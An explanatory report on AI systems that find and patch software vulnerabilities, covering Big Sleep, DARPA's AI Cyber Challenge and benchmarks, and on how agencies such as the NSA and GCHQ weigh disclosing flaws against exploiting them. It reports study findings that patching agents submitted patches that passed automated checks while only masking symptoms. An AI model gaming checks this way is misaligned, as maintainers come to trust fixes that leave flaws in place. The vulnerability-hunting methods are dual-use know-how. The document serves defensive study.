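# AI detection of software vulnerabilities and its use by national security agencies

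## Software flaws and the agencies that both repair and exploit them

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do something its owner did not allow. Criminals and spies use these mistakes to get into other people's computers. Finding new ones in well-examined software used to be slow work for a few experts. AI systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now do the same work. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the published evidence, traces the change to 2024, when Google's Big Sleep system reported previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, almost always without human intervention.

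Intelligence and military agencies have conflicting interests in software flaws. They need flaws repaired to protect their own government's computers, but they also look for unrepaired flaws so they can break into other governments' computers.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

An office might use a program to book meeting rooms. Each booking has a number, and employees can open their own bookings to see the room, the guests and the subject of the meeting. An ordinary bug might make the program show every meeting an hour late after the clocks change in spring. People would miss meetings, but nobody would gain access to anything they shouldn't have. The program would have a vulnerability if it checked that the person requesting a booking had logged in, but not that the booking was theirs. An employee could then request a colleague's booking and read whom the colleague is meeting and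 why. Daily use would probably never reveal this flaw, because people who request only their own bookings get the right answer every time.

The CVE Program's *Terminology*, a glossary from the body that catalogues publicly disclosed flaws, defines a vulnerability as a weakness whose exploitation harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, meaning that secrets leak, somebody tampers with data, or the system stops working. The booking flaw leaks secrets, but only once somebody exploits it. IEEE, the engineers' association, notes that harm also requires an attacker who has a way to reach the flaw and the ability to exploit it. If the booking program runs only on the office's internal network, strangers have no easy way to reach it, but a dishonest employee does.

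An exploit is a working program or procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. In this example, it might be a short script that collects the guest list of every meeting in the company. Turning a flaw into an exploit can take much more work. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products, explains that its reports typically cover one part of a longer exploit chain, and that an attacker would need substantial extra research to complete the chain and make it reliable. The team wrote this when people did nearly all of this work by hand.

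A flaw that the program's maker does not know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to work on a fix. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. For the booking program, one extra check would be enough. A patch protects only the machines on which it is installed, and Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that patches for client software, the kind that runs on employees' own machines, can take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of the machines in enterprises. Meanwhile, an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. A vulnerability can therefore stay useful to intruders long after it has stopped being a zero-day.

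Software makers with several flaws to repair use severity ratings to decide which to fix first. The usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), runs from 0 to 10 and combines how easily an attacker could use a flaw with how much harm would follow. The US National Vulnerability Database adds these scores to public entries, as PentesterLab's *CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures)* notes. The booking flaw would score somewhere in the middle because the intruder needs a login and can read data but not alter it. A flaw that let any stranger on the internet take over the server would score near the top. Silvanovich (2026), writing for Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure*, points out that a flaw's severity does not affect how likely attackers are to discover it.

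Most flaws that become public receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE Records*, each record holds a unique number, a brief description and references to reports or advisories. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in encryption software that many websites relied on, is CVE-2014-0160. The number lets a vendor in one country and a hospital in another be sure that they mean the same flaw. Zero-days that a government or a criminal group keeps to itself have no public record, so a count of CVE records measures how much people disclose and is a poor guide to how many flaws exist or who already knows about them.

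### The search before AI

People searched for software flaws for several reasons before AI systems began to do so. Software makers employed security teams to find mistakes before outsiders could. Independent researchers searched out of interest, to build a reputation, or to earn a bounty, a payment that a maker offers for a private report. Exploit brokers bought zero-days and working exploits and resold them, often to governments, which also had their own searchers. A researcher who found a valuable flaw could therefore report it to the maker for a bounty, which led to a patch, or sell it to a broker, whose customers paid for it to stay unrepaired.

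Governments treat the supply of zero-days as a strategic matter. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) describes an Atlantic Council report that drew on interviews with security researchers and intelligence officials. The report suggests that the United States must strengthen its exploit development to remain competitive with China.

Searchers had two main kinds of automated tools. One, the fuzzer, runs a program over and over, often millions of times, on random or deliberately malformed input and records every crash. Many crashes come from mistakes in how the program handles memory, which an attacker can sometimes use to take control of the machine. Anyone can confirm a crash by running the program on the same input again. But a fuzzer would miss the flaw in the booking program, because the program does not crash when it returns the wrong person's guest list.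 Fuzzers also do badly on code that random input seldom reaches, such as a routine that runs only after a long and exact sequence of steps.

A static analyser reads the code without running it and flags patterns known to be risky, for instance data from outside that reaches a sensitive operation unchecked. It can cover code that no test ever runs, but it also raises false alarms. Lbath and colleagues observe that many of the candidates from both methods turn out not to be real flaws, which is why human experts still had to sort, prove and repair them. A static analyser would probably miss the booking flaw too, because the flaw is a missing line, and noticing that requires knowing that guest lists are private. Unless somebody has written that rule down in a form the analyser can apply, finding the flaw takes a person who understands what the program is for.

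Few people are skilled at finding flaws by reading code, and they read slowly, so some flaws went undetected for a long time. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* discusses flaws as old as 27 years that Anthropic's model found in basic open-source code after millions of automated tests and many experts had missed them. The piece is an interview with two former US officials, one of whom advises Anthropic.

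### Coordinated disclosure and the second finder

Someone who finds a software flaw and wants it fixed usually tells the maker privately and allows a fixed time, customarily 90 days, to issue a fix before the details become public. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, is a compromise between publishing immediately, which would reveal the flaw to attackers before a patch exists, and telling only the maker, who could then leave the flaw unfixed.

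Google's researchers adopted the deadline because they were disappointed with letting vendors set the timing. Project Zero recalls that they had done so for more than a decade, during which many fixes took over six months and some never came. Of the 1,927 flaws that the team counted under deadlines between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day extension. The other 60 became public with no patch available. The team defends this seemingly reckless practice by arguing that anyone skilled enough to turn a report into a reliable attack could usually have built a similar one without it, which assumes that few attackers have such skill.

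The waiting period is also based on the assumption that nobody else will find the flaw before the maker repairs it. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how safe that assumption is. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, studied a collection of privately held zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders rediscover about 5.7 per cent of such vulnerabilities a year. The risk of rediscovery in the first 90 days was below 1 per cent, and the average exploit had a life expectancy of 6.9 years, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. These estimates suggest that a 90-day wait adds very little risk.

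*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rate of rediscovery than the RAND study. Independent parties had rediscovered 12.7 per cent of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, and the rate was 10.8 per cent for Google's Chrome browser and 21.9 per cent for its Android phone system. The two results do not flatly contradict each other, because the studies drew on different kinds of flaw and measured different things. Lawfare's objection to the RAND data applies with some force to both. A government most needs to know how often a foreign intelligence service finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, and a study of flaws that came to light cannot observe that directly.

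Even at the low figure of 5.7 per cent a year, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within 6.9 years would be about one in three if the rate held steady. That risk matters to an agency that hopes to use a flaw for years, though a vendor that needs three months to repair one can ignore it.

The number of flaws in a program also matters. If only a handful are left, searchers will tend to find the same ones, but if there are thousands, they will mostly find different ones, and repairing one flaw takes little away from an attacker. Experts disagree about how common flaws are. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes the security writer Dan Geer, who thinks vulnerabilities are scarce enough for a buyer to corner the market, and Bruce Schneier, who calls them plentiful but unevenly spread. The paper itself argues that any modern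 software in use always has more to find. The measurements that Lbath and colleagues collect are also mixed. One study found no clear depletion in mature software, while another found a decline in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits.

AI may make collisions common even where flaws are plentiful, since people who use similar models on the same code are likely to get similar results. This seems to be happening with the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. The kernel mailing list's *Documentation* patch on security bugs tells reporters to treat any bug they found with AI help as public, because several researchers keep finding such bugs at once, "often on the same day". *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the maintainers expanded this rule in November 2026 and that they think secrecy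 would "protect nobody". Silvanovich gives the same risk as one reason Project Zero will shorten its deadlines. These impressions deserve weight because they come from people who handle the reports every day, but they do not provide a new annual rate to compare with RAND's 5.7 per cent.

### Who attacks and who defends

In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) does both jobs. It collects foreign signals intelligence, which comes from other countries' communications and electronic systems, and it defends national security systems, the government networks that handle classified or military business. The NSA also says it enables "computer network operations", the official term for work that includes breaking into networks. It lists combined defence and offence operations with government partners on the page about its defensive work.

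US Cyber Command, the military's counterpart, defends the Defense Department's networks, supports commanders with operations in cyberspace and helps defend the country against cyberattack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) says that the command absorbed two older task forces, one for defence and one for attack, and that its commander also directs the NSA. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is responsible for civilian federal networks. It also advises private companies and has no spying mission.

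In Britain, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ does both jobs. It gathers intelligence abroad, much as the NSA does, and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns and advises British organisations, as CISA does American ones. Because the NCSC is a division of GCHQ, according to ITPro's *What is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)*, a British hospital that reports a flaw to the NCSC is reporting it to part of an intelligence agency.

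Suppose the booking program has sold well, and ministries in Washington, London, Moscow and Beijing all run it. An NSA analyst notices the missing check. If the agency tells the maker, the maker patches the program for every customer, since it cannot patch it for friendly governments alone. American meetings are then private again, but the agency cannot read the Russian guest lists. If the agency says nothing, it can read the Russian lists for as long as the flaw lasts, but anyone else who finds the flaw can read the American ones.

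Keeping a software flaw secret has a value that can be estimated in money. RAND estimated that a US cyber-weapons programme would need roughly $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five weapons working. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long the underlying vulnerabilities will last. Reporting a flaw to the vendor may make such a weapon useless, but if an agency keeps the flaw secret, someone else may find it. Herr told CyberScoop that if rediscovery is as common as his study suggests, agencies should keep fewer flaws or apply stricter scrutiny to each decision to keep one.

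Intelligence agencies sometimes want to disclose flaws. Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, write that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose them to the vendor. Ablon, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, writes that commercial interests and relations with international partners are at stake as well as attack and defence. An American company loses foreign customers, for example, if they suspect that the US government deliberately leaves the company's products vulnerable.

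Policymakers in Washington are still debating whether one person should oversee both tasks. According to General Timothy Haugh, who later led both the NSA and Cyber Command, a 2022 study concluded that giving them separate leaders would make protecting the country more costly and less decisive. The Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence sponsored that study, and the Congressional Research Service raises the possibility of a study from outside their departments. The conclusion, as Haugh reported it, concerns the cost and decisiveness of operations and does not address whether a joint commander is more inclined to keep a flaw secret than to report it.

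The US government faced this conflict for years before it had a common process for resolving it. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* dates American offensive use of vulnerabilities to the 1990s at the latest. In the early 2000s the NSA created an internal procedure for comparing the intelligence it would gain with what it would lose, but until 2010 agencies had no process for sharing what they knew or for weighing attack against defence. For most of that decade, then, the NSA weighed these interests itself, though it had a stake in both outcomes. The later Vulnerabilities Equities Process brings other departments into the decision to disclose a zero-day or keep it.

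## How an AI system finds and confirms a flaw

An AI system finds and confirms a flaw through roughly the same sequence of steps as a human researcher. It picks a part of the program to examine, reads the code, guesses what might go wrong and tests the guess. If the test supports the guess, the system produces evidence, checks whether it has already reported the same flaw, writes a report and, in some designs, proposes a repair. The language model reads the code and makes the guesses, while ordinary software runs the program, records crashes and, in the more careful designs, determines whether the evidence confirms the flaw.

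### From single samples to whole programs

Researchers first used language models as classifiers, showing a model a piece of code and asking whether it contained a vulnerability. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Detecting Security Vulnerabilities* (2023) tested 16 models on 5,000 separate code samples and found them only modestly effective. Part of the problem was that the models were given each sample in isolation. In the booking program, the function that fetches a booking is harmless if another function has already checked whose booking it is, so a model shown only one of the two cannot determine whether the code is vulnerable.

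Other researchers used models to help fuzzers. A fuzzer needs a small driver program that feeds input to the code under test, and some sample inputs to start from. A model can write both. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) credits this kind of fuzzing with finding a decades-old bug in OpenSSL, the encryption software that had contained Heartbleed. The fuzzer still did the searching and missed the same kinds of bugs as before.

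An agent does more of the search itself. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's work as a loop in which the model looks at the current state of the task, chooses an action such as running a tool, sees the result and chooses again. The software that supplies the tools and checks the results is called the harness.

Glazunov and Brand (2024) built an early system of this kind, Naptime, at Google's Project Zero. Its model had a code browser for finding a function and every place that uses it, a way to run short scripts for calculations, and a debugger for pausing the program and inspecting its memory. When the model reported success, a separate controller checked whether the program had crashed. The system also made several independent attempts at each problem, because models were bad at pursuing several ideas within one attempt.

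Glazunov and Brand tested Naptime on a Meta benchmark that had originally given models a whole source file and allowed a single answer with no reasoning. In that format, GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 out of 1 on buffer overflows, mistakes in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside. With Naptime and twenty attempts, it scored 1.00. The extra attempts explain only a little of this gain, since the model reached 0.20 with twenty attempts in the original format and 0.71 with a single attempt using Naptime's tools. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, hardly benefited from the tools, scoring 0.21 with them and 0.19 without them after twenty attempts each. Glazunov and Brand concluded that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use the tools in combination.

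### The SQLite flaw of 2024

Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind. In 2024 Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The SQLite developers fixed it the day they received the report, before the faulty code reached an official release (Google Project Zero, 2024).

People made the first decisions. The team chose SQLite because another group's system had recently found a bug in it, and the team wondered whether it had a more serious one. They collected recent changes to the code and discarded the trivial ones by hand. They then gave the agent a change and the programmer's description of it, and asked it to look for related problems that might remain. Attackers use the same method without AI, because a mistake fixed in one place often still exists in another.

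The agent, running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, read the change and guessed that SQLite might mishandle certain conditions in a query. The guess was vague, but it helped the agent choose which function to read first. After exploring the surrounding code, the agent tried to run a modified version of a test included with the change. The test failed because it needed an add-on that the team's copy of SQLite lacked. The agent identified the problem from the error message, searched the code for a built-in component that could replace the add-on, and rewrote the test to use it.

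The rewritten test caused a crash, but in a different function from the one the agent had set out to examine. SQLite used a negative number as a special marker in a field that otherwise held a column's position, and the crashing function treated the marker as an ordinary position. The team had built SQLite with extra internal checks switched on, one of which stopped the program at the mistake. A normal build would have continued and overwritten a neighbouring value in memory, which an attacker could probably have exploited. Once the agent had a crash to explain, its reasoning became much more exact, and the team judged its final summary almost ready to send to the developers.

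Fuzzers had missed the flaw partly because nobody had aimed them at it. One standard fuzzing set-up left out the affected component, and another contained an older version of the function. The team then aimed a fuzzer at the right component and ran it for 150 hours of processor time without finding the flaw. In 2024, the team still thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably have been at least as effective as its agent, which used a model that is now several generations old.

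### The AI Cyber Challenge

People chose Big Sleep's target and read its results. DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, for systems that had to work without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper on its system, compares the challenge with an earlier DARPA contest that ended in 2016, in which machines attacked and repaired simplified programs on an artificial computer. The AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source code.

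The fullest account is *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2026), by Zhang, Park and colleagues, who include organisers and members of the winning team. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final, where their systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on model use. Some tasks were to find flaws anywhere in a program, and others were to find flaws only in a set of recent changes. The teams could not touch their systems once the round began, so a single failure could stop a system from operating (*PatchIsland*, 2026).

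The organisers had planted 63 flaws. Most were new but modelled on old cases, so that a model could not recall the answer from its training. A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points, a working patch up to 6, and a judgement on whether a static analyser's alert was valid up to 1. Systems could also earn up to 7 points for linking findings that belonged to the same flaw, or lose up to 7 for linking them wrongly. Late answers earned as little as half the points, and a system with many wrong answers lost part of its total.

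The seven finalist systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 22 (37 per cent) and patched 15 (25 per cent), according to DARPA (2024). The finalists also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, with patches for 11, while Zhang and colleagues, working later from the contest database, count 25, with patches for 12. In a follow-up programme that ended in March 2026, the finalists found 83 vulnerabilities in real software, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

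DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task is any single success, whether a proof, a patch, a verdict on an alert or a set of linked findings. The same slides give total spending of $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions, correct and incorrect, after removing duplicates, so the official average probably counts many repeats. Dividing total spending by the 72 distinct flaws in DARPA's own count gives about $5,000 per flaw. This somewhat overstates the systems' cost, since seven teams were paying to find the same flaws, but it is more useful to a buyer than the cost per task.

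### Choosing where to look

Glazunov and Brand remark that much of security research is finding the right places to look. Large programs have millions of lines, and a model that reads everything with equal care will use most of its computation on code that has no flaws.

Recent code changes are a good starting point, as they were for Big Sleep. Zhang and colleagues found that the contest systems discovered 22 planted flaws that plain fuzzing had missed, 15 of them in tasks that showed the system what had just changed. When there is no change to start from, ordinary software can narrow the search. DeepSec, the open-source scanner that Galea Curmi and Wilde used, searches for suspicious patterns and passes only the matching files to the model. Other systems use the model to help rank possible flaws. Two of the finalists, Shellphish and Lacrosse, combined weighted votes to decide which ones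 to pursue, and Theori's system used the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words as a sign of confidence that takes little computation to obtain.

Any filter can discard the file that contains the flaw. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) warns that the final report then usually looks the same as a report on clean code. Published evaluations have not measured how often the harness itself loses flaws this way.

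### Reading code and forming a hypothesis

At this step, language models offer something that fuzzers and static analysers do not. A model is trained on a great deal of text about software and offices, so it can notice the missing check in the booking program without a written rule. Galea Curmi and Wilde give some evidence of this. Their confirmed findings in one real program included 25 authentication or authorisation failures, the same kind of flaw as the one in the booking program.

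A good hypothesis usually depends on several functions. *RepoAudit* (2025) describes an agent that moves through a whole repository as a human auditor would, reasoning separately about each path the program can take. The paths matter because a risky line is a flaw only if some path leads to it with bad data. The booking function, for example, is flawed only if some route to it skips the ownership check. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its model, RepoAudit found 185 previously unknown bugs in nine well-known projects, and developers confirmed or fixed 174 of them.

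Designers also have to decide whether a single model should handle the whole loop or specialists should divide it, a distinction made by Nie and colleagues. The contest included both kinds of system. For repairs, Trail of Bits used a chain of four agents, which found the cause, chose a strategy, wrote the change and reviewed failures. The team avoided the most expensive reasoning models, expecting a mid-range model to be good enough once the problem was broken into small pieces. The team called All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain kept its architecture simple and ran 23 strategies through it. The contest results don't show which approach works better, because Zhang and colleagues did not test the components separately and the teams differed in too many other ways.

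All of these systems read source code. Someone examining a commercial product from outside often has only the compiled program, which consists of machine instructions and lacks most of the names and comments that explain the code. Nie and colleagues explain that agents working on compiled programs must first use older analysis tools to recover some of the source code's structure. An intelligence agency studying a foreign company's product will often have only the compiled program, so results on open-source code may overstate what the same system could do with that product.

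### Testing the hypothesis and proving the flaw

A model's explanation of a flaw can be fluent but wrong, so the better designs require the model to produce evidence that a machine can check. For memory errors, this is normally a crash. The harness builds the program with a sanitiser, an add-on that stops the program as soon as it misuses memory, and then runs the model's input to see whether the program stops.

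Most finalists combined models with fuzzers because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Fuzzers are fast but bad at generating input that must follow strict rules, such as a PDF file or a web address in an unusual encoding. A model can work out those rules from the code, so six of the seven teams had models write starting inputs for their fuzzers. In five systems, the fuzzers also worked from the model's failed attempts, in case one was nearly right.

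To see what the models added, Zhang and colleagues ran plain fuzzing on the planted flaws under laboratory conditions. It found 34 of the 63. It caught 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs tend to have more structure. Six of the contest systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways, so the models probably explain most of these additional finds.

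Models did poorly when the right input required a long chain of exact calculation. Neither the contest systems nor the fuzzer solved two flaws that could be reached only through several steps of encryption or similar scrambling, where a small early error ruins the result. Other failures were unrelated to reasoning. One flaw caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but some systems ran it once, detected no crash and discarded a valid proof. Another flaw needed a particular sanitiser, and only Trail of Bits handled it correctly.

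The booking flaw needs a different kind of proof. A system has to set up a test copy with two users and show that one can read the other's guest list, which means that somebody must first define what counts as a violation. Many harnesses add a cheaper filter before this stage and ask the model to review its own finding in a fresh session. Galea Curmi and Wilde checked what this filter discards. Of 1,232 reports that models had explicitly rejected, later review found 680 to be true and 541 false. Most of the damage was harmless, because the model had often kept another report of the same flaw. After allowing for that, the models had kept 3,979 confirmed findings and lost 455, roughly one in ten. (Those totals add up the results of every run, so they count the same flaw many times, and they include ordinary bugs.)

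### Removing duplicates and writing the report

One flaw can cause thousands of crashes, but the maintainer needs only one report of it. Systems usually compare the chain of functions that was active at each crash and treat matching chains as one flaw. This method can merge separate flaws or count one flaw many times. Several systems merged five separate flaws that had been planted a few lines apart in a single large function. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of one flaw before it broke down. Flaws that don't cause crashes are harder to match, because two models may describe the same missing check in quite different words. Galea Curmi and Wilde used both automatic matching and model judgement to reduce their reports to 265 distinct security flaws.

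A vulnerability report has to include the flaw's location, cause and severity. Models write the prose well, as Big Sleep's summary showed, but are less good at judging severity. According to Galea Curmi and Wilde, maintainers' feedback suggests that models usually overstate it, partly because they don't have information about protections outside the code, such as a firewall.

The contest also tested whether systems could assess reports they had not produced. The organisers sent out 13 alerts, 8 of them valid, in the format of a static analyser. Systems that used a model to judge the alerts could rule on all 13, and the best got 10 right. Systems that accepted an alert only when they had a matching proof could not reject the 5 false ones, because failing to trigger a flaw doesn't show that it is absent, a problem that maintainers also face when they receive unproven reports.

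### Proposing a fix and checking it

Once they have a proof of the flaw, most systems repair it in the same way. The model works out the cause and changes the code. Ordinary software then rebuilds the program, runs the proof again and runs the project's own tests. If any step fails, the software sends the failure back to the model for another try. The winning system, Atlantis, had eight different patching agents and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed. Three finalists also tried to repair flaws that they had found but could not trigger. They delayed submitting these patches to limit the penalty for mistakes.

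Google's CodeMender focuses on repair. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) presents it as an agent that improves code security automatically, and Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* describes a harness around a language model that finds, verifies and fixes flaws. According to Briefly's *Google DeepMind Introduces CodeMender, an AI Agent for Automated Code Repair*, the model works with fuzzers, code analysers and mathematical solvers, and people see only the patches that have passed automatic checks. CodeMender contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in its first six months. A later commercial version runs its proofs in a sealed environment that the customer controls, and uses a language model to judge the fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* says this is meant to guarantee that a fix won't break important functions.

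A patch can pass automatic checks and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two general patching agents the proofs for the flaws planted in the contest and had experts read every patch that passed the checks. One agent, a 2025 version of Anthropic's Claude Code, produced passing patches for 53 flaws, but 20 of those patches were wrong. The other produced passing patches for 57 flaws, of which 26 were wrong. Some patches hid the symptom, for instance by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing the cause. One stopped an image program from crashing but gave it the wrong colours along the edges. Another removed a crash but introduced a memory leak.

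The best contest systems did somewhat better. About 84 per cent of Atlantis's patches were correct, as were 79 per cent of those from Trail of Bits. Shellphish fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes and got all 11 of its patches right, though that is a small sample. Lbath and colleagues conclude from such evidence that passing the proof and the tests is necessary but not sufficient. A person who knows the program still has to read the change.

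### What the harness adds to the model

Galea Curmi and Wilde tried to measure how much this surrounding software contributes. They ran four models under different conditions on about 150 files from a production program whose flaws were not yet public. The simplest condition used a minimal prompt. A second added detailed security instructions, and a third also added a map of the code showing which functions call which and where outside data enters. The table gives the number of confirmed security flaws per run, averaged over two runs.

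| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed instructions | Instructions and code map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B (small) | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GLM-5.1 (mid-range) | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Composer-2.5 (strong, cheap) | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (strongest of the four) | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |

Their headline result compares the first column with the last, weighting each flaw by severity. On that measure the harness adds 86 per cent for Gemma, 36 per cent for GLM, 20 per cent for Composer and 2 per cent for GPT-5.5, which suggests that strong models hardly need the help. But the middle column shows that the instructions alone helped all four models, and that adding the map helped only Gemma. GLM did much worse with the map than without it. GLM's runs with instructions alone also cost about five times as much as its minimal runs, so some of its gain may come from doing more work. With two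 runs per condition, on one program, a difference of a few flaws means little.

In Naptime, by contrast, the weaker model gained least, probably because Naptime gave its models tools, which a weak model struggles to use. Galea Curmi and Wilde's map gave the models facts instead. When the researchers replaced most of the map with a tool for looking up the same facts, Gemma used the tool in only 3 of 32 batches of files per run.

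In a comparison of 24 pairings of a model with agent software, the best pairing found 60 per cent of the 265 known flaws over two runs, and 14 per cent of the flaws were each found by only one model. On average, a single run found between 68 and 91 per cent of the flaws that the same model found in two. A single scan by one model that finds no flaws is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe.

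The results of the AI Cyber Challenge suggest that a harness also needs to run reliably. Atlantis won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the score gap between teams to stability. One project, the network analyser Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space once built, which probably crippled two systems that had been doing well. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only plain fuzzing and simple patching would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably. Members of the winning team helped write this assessment, although it does not especially favour their own more elaborate techniques.

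Reliability in one setting also doesn't carry over to another. All seven finalists released their code, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that others largely couldn't use the systems, because each depended on contest infrastructure that no longer existed. After Chin, Kim and colleagues rebuilt Atlantis to run on ordinary machines, it found 10 previously unknown bugs in 8 open-source projects.

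## Checking whether the reported flaws are real

A system that looks for software flaws can report flaws that don't exist and miss real ones. Precision is the share of its reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of the real flaws in the code that it reports. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so a claim of "95 per cent accuracy" is of little use to a buyer unless the company says which of the two it measured and on what code.

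### Why a good detector can raise mostly false alarms

Precision depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of the code that is flawed. For example, a program might have 10,000 functions, 50 of which contain a vulnerability. A detector that catches 80 per cent of the flawed functions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,950 sound ones would raise 40 correct alerts and about 498 false ones, a precision of about 7 per cent.

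Suppose the team then adds a step that tries to confirm each alert, for example by making the program crash. The step keeps 90 per cent of the true alerts and 2 per cent of the false ones.

| | Real flaws reported | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 40 | 498 | 7% | 80% |
| Detector and confirming step | 36 | 10 | 78% | 72% |

Which version is better depends on who handles the alerts. A volunteer maintainer may stop reading after a dozen false alarms, and would gladly miss 4 real flaws to avoid nearly 490 false ones. An intelligence agency that needs only one way into a foreign network can tolerate hundreds of false alarms if a machine tests them.

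The 90 per cent in this example is close to the average that Galea Curmi and Wilde measured for models reviewing their own reports, but models differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol kept about 98 per cent of its real findings, while one version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro kept about 77 per cent.

### Tests on flaws that are already known

Early test sets made detectors look much better than they were. Some contained a far higher share of flawed functions than real programs do. If half of the 10,000 functions had been flawed, the same detector would have raised 4,000 correct alerts and 250 false ones, for a precision of 94 per cent instead of 7. Other test sets labelled sound code as flawed or contained near-copies of functions from the detectors' training data. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a cleaner set called PrimeVul.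 One model's combined score for precision and recall was 68 per cent on an older set and 3 per cent on PrimeVul.

In PrimeVul, a model still judges one function at a time. CyberGym, a newer benchmark, gives an agent the code of a real open-source program with a known flaw, usually along with a description of the flaw. The agent must produce an input that triggers the flaw in the old version of the program but not in the repaired one. Scores are now high. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a success rate of 84.5 per cent for Anthropic's agent software Claude Code running GLM-5.3, an open-weight model.

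An agent that has read a description of a flaw mostly has to prove that the flaw exists rather than find it. CyberGym's hardest setting therefore omits the description. Galea Curmi and Wilde tested four models on 21 flaws without descriptions, though they pointed each model to the right file. The best model found 17 of the flaws, or 19 when it also had a map of the code. The smallest model found 4, or 5 with the map.

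BountyBench tests whether agents can detect, exploit and patch flaws in real systems. Companies had paid bounties for these flaws, and the benchmark measures the results by the dollar value of those bounties. Lbath and colleagues judge that agents were already patching the flaws at an expert's rate in May 2025, as long as a person prepared each target.

These benchmarks are limited, however high the scores get, because somebody has already chosen the flaw, built a working copy of the program and decided what counts as success. Every CyberGym task contains a flaw, so a high score does not measure how many false alarms the agent would raise on ordinary code. An agent that finds a different, equally real flaw usually gets no credit.

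Another problem is contamination, where a model appears to discover a flaw that was already described in its training data. This can happen because CVE records, advisories and fixes are public, and developers train models on huge amounts of public text. Galea Curmi and Wilde point to ZeroDayBench, a test with 22 new critical flaws, as one attempt to avoid this. The flaws in their own target were unpublished, which also reduces the risk, but the code was public and the models may have been trained on it.

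### Warnings from whole projects

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) tested eleven tools on entire projects. Five were specialised systems built around language models, and four were traditional static analysers. The other two were general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both companies now have stronger models.

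The first part of the study measured recall on 265 known flaws of eight kinds. (The number matches Galea Curmi and Wilde's 265 by coincidence.) Claude Code found 192 of them, or 72 per cent, and Codex found 165, or 62 per cent. CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, found 37. RepoAudit, the agent that audits whole repositories, covered only the 110 flaws in C and C++ programs. It found none with its original model and 2 with GPT-5.4.

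Many of the misses occurred because large projects write their own functions for common jobs such as reserving and releasing memory. A tool that doesn't recognise those functions can't detect when a program fails to call one. When Li and colleagues gave the tools a list of the relevant functions for 50 memory leaks, the number Claude Code found rose from 40 to 48, and the number Codex found rose from 34 to 45. A maintainer who knows the project could supply such a list.

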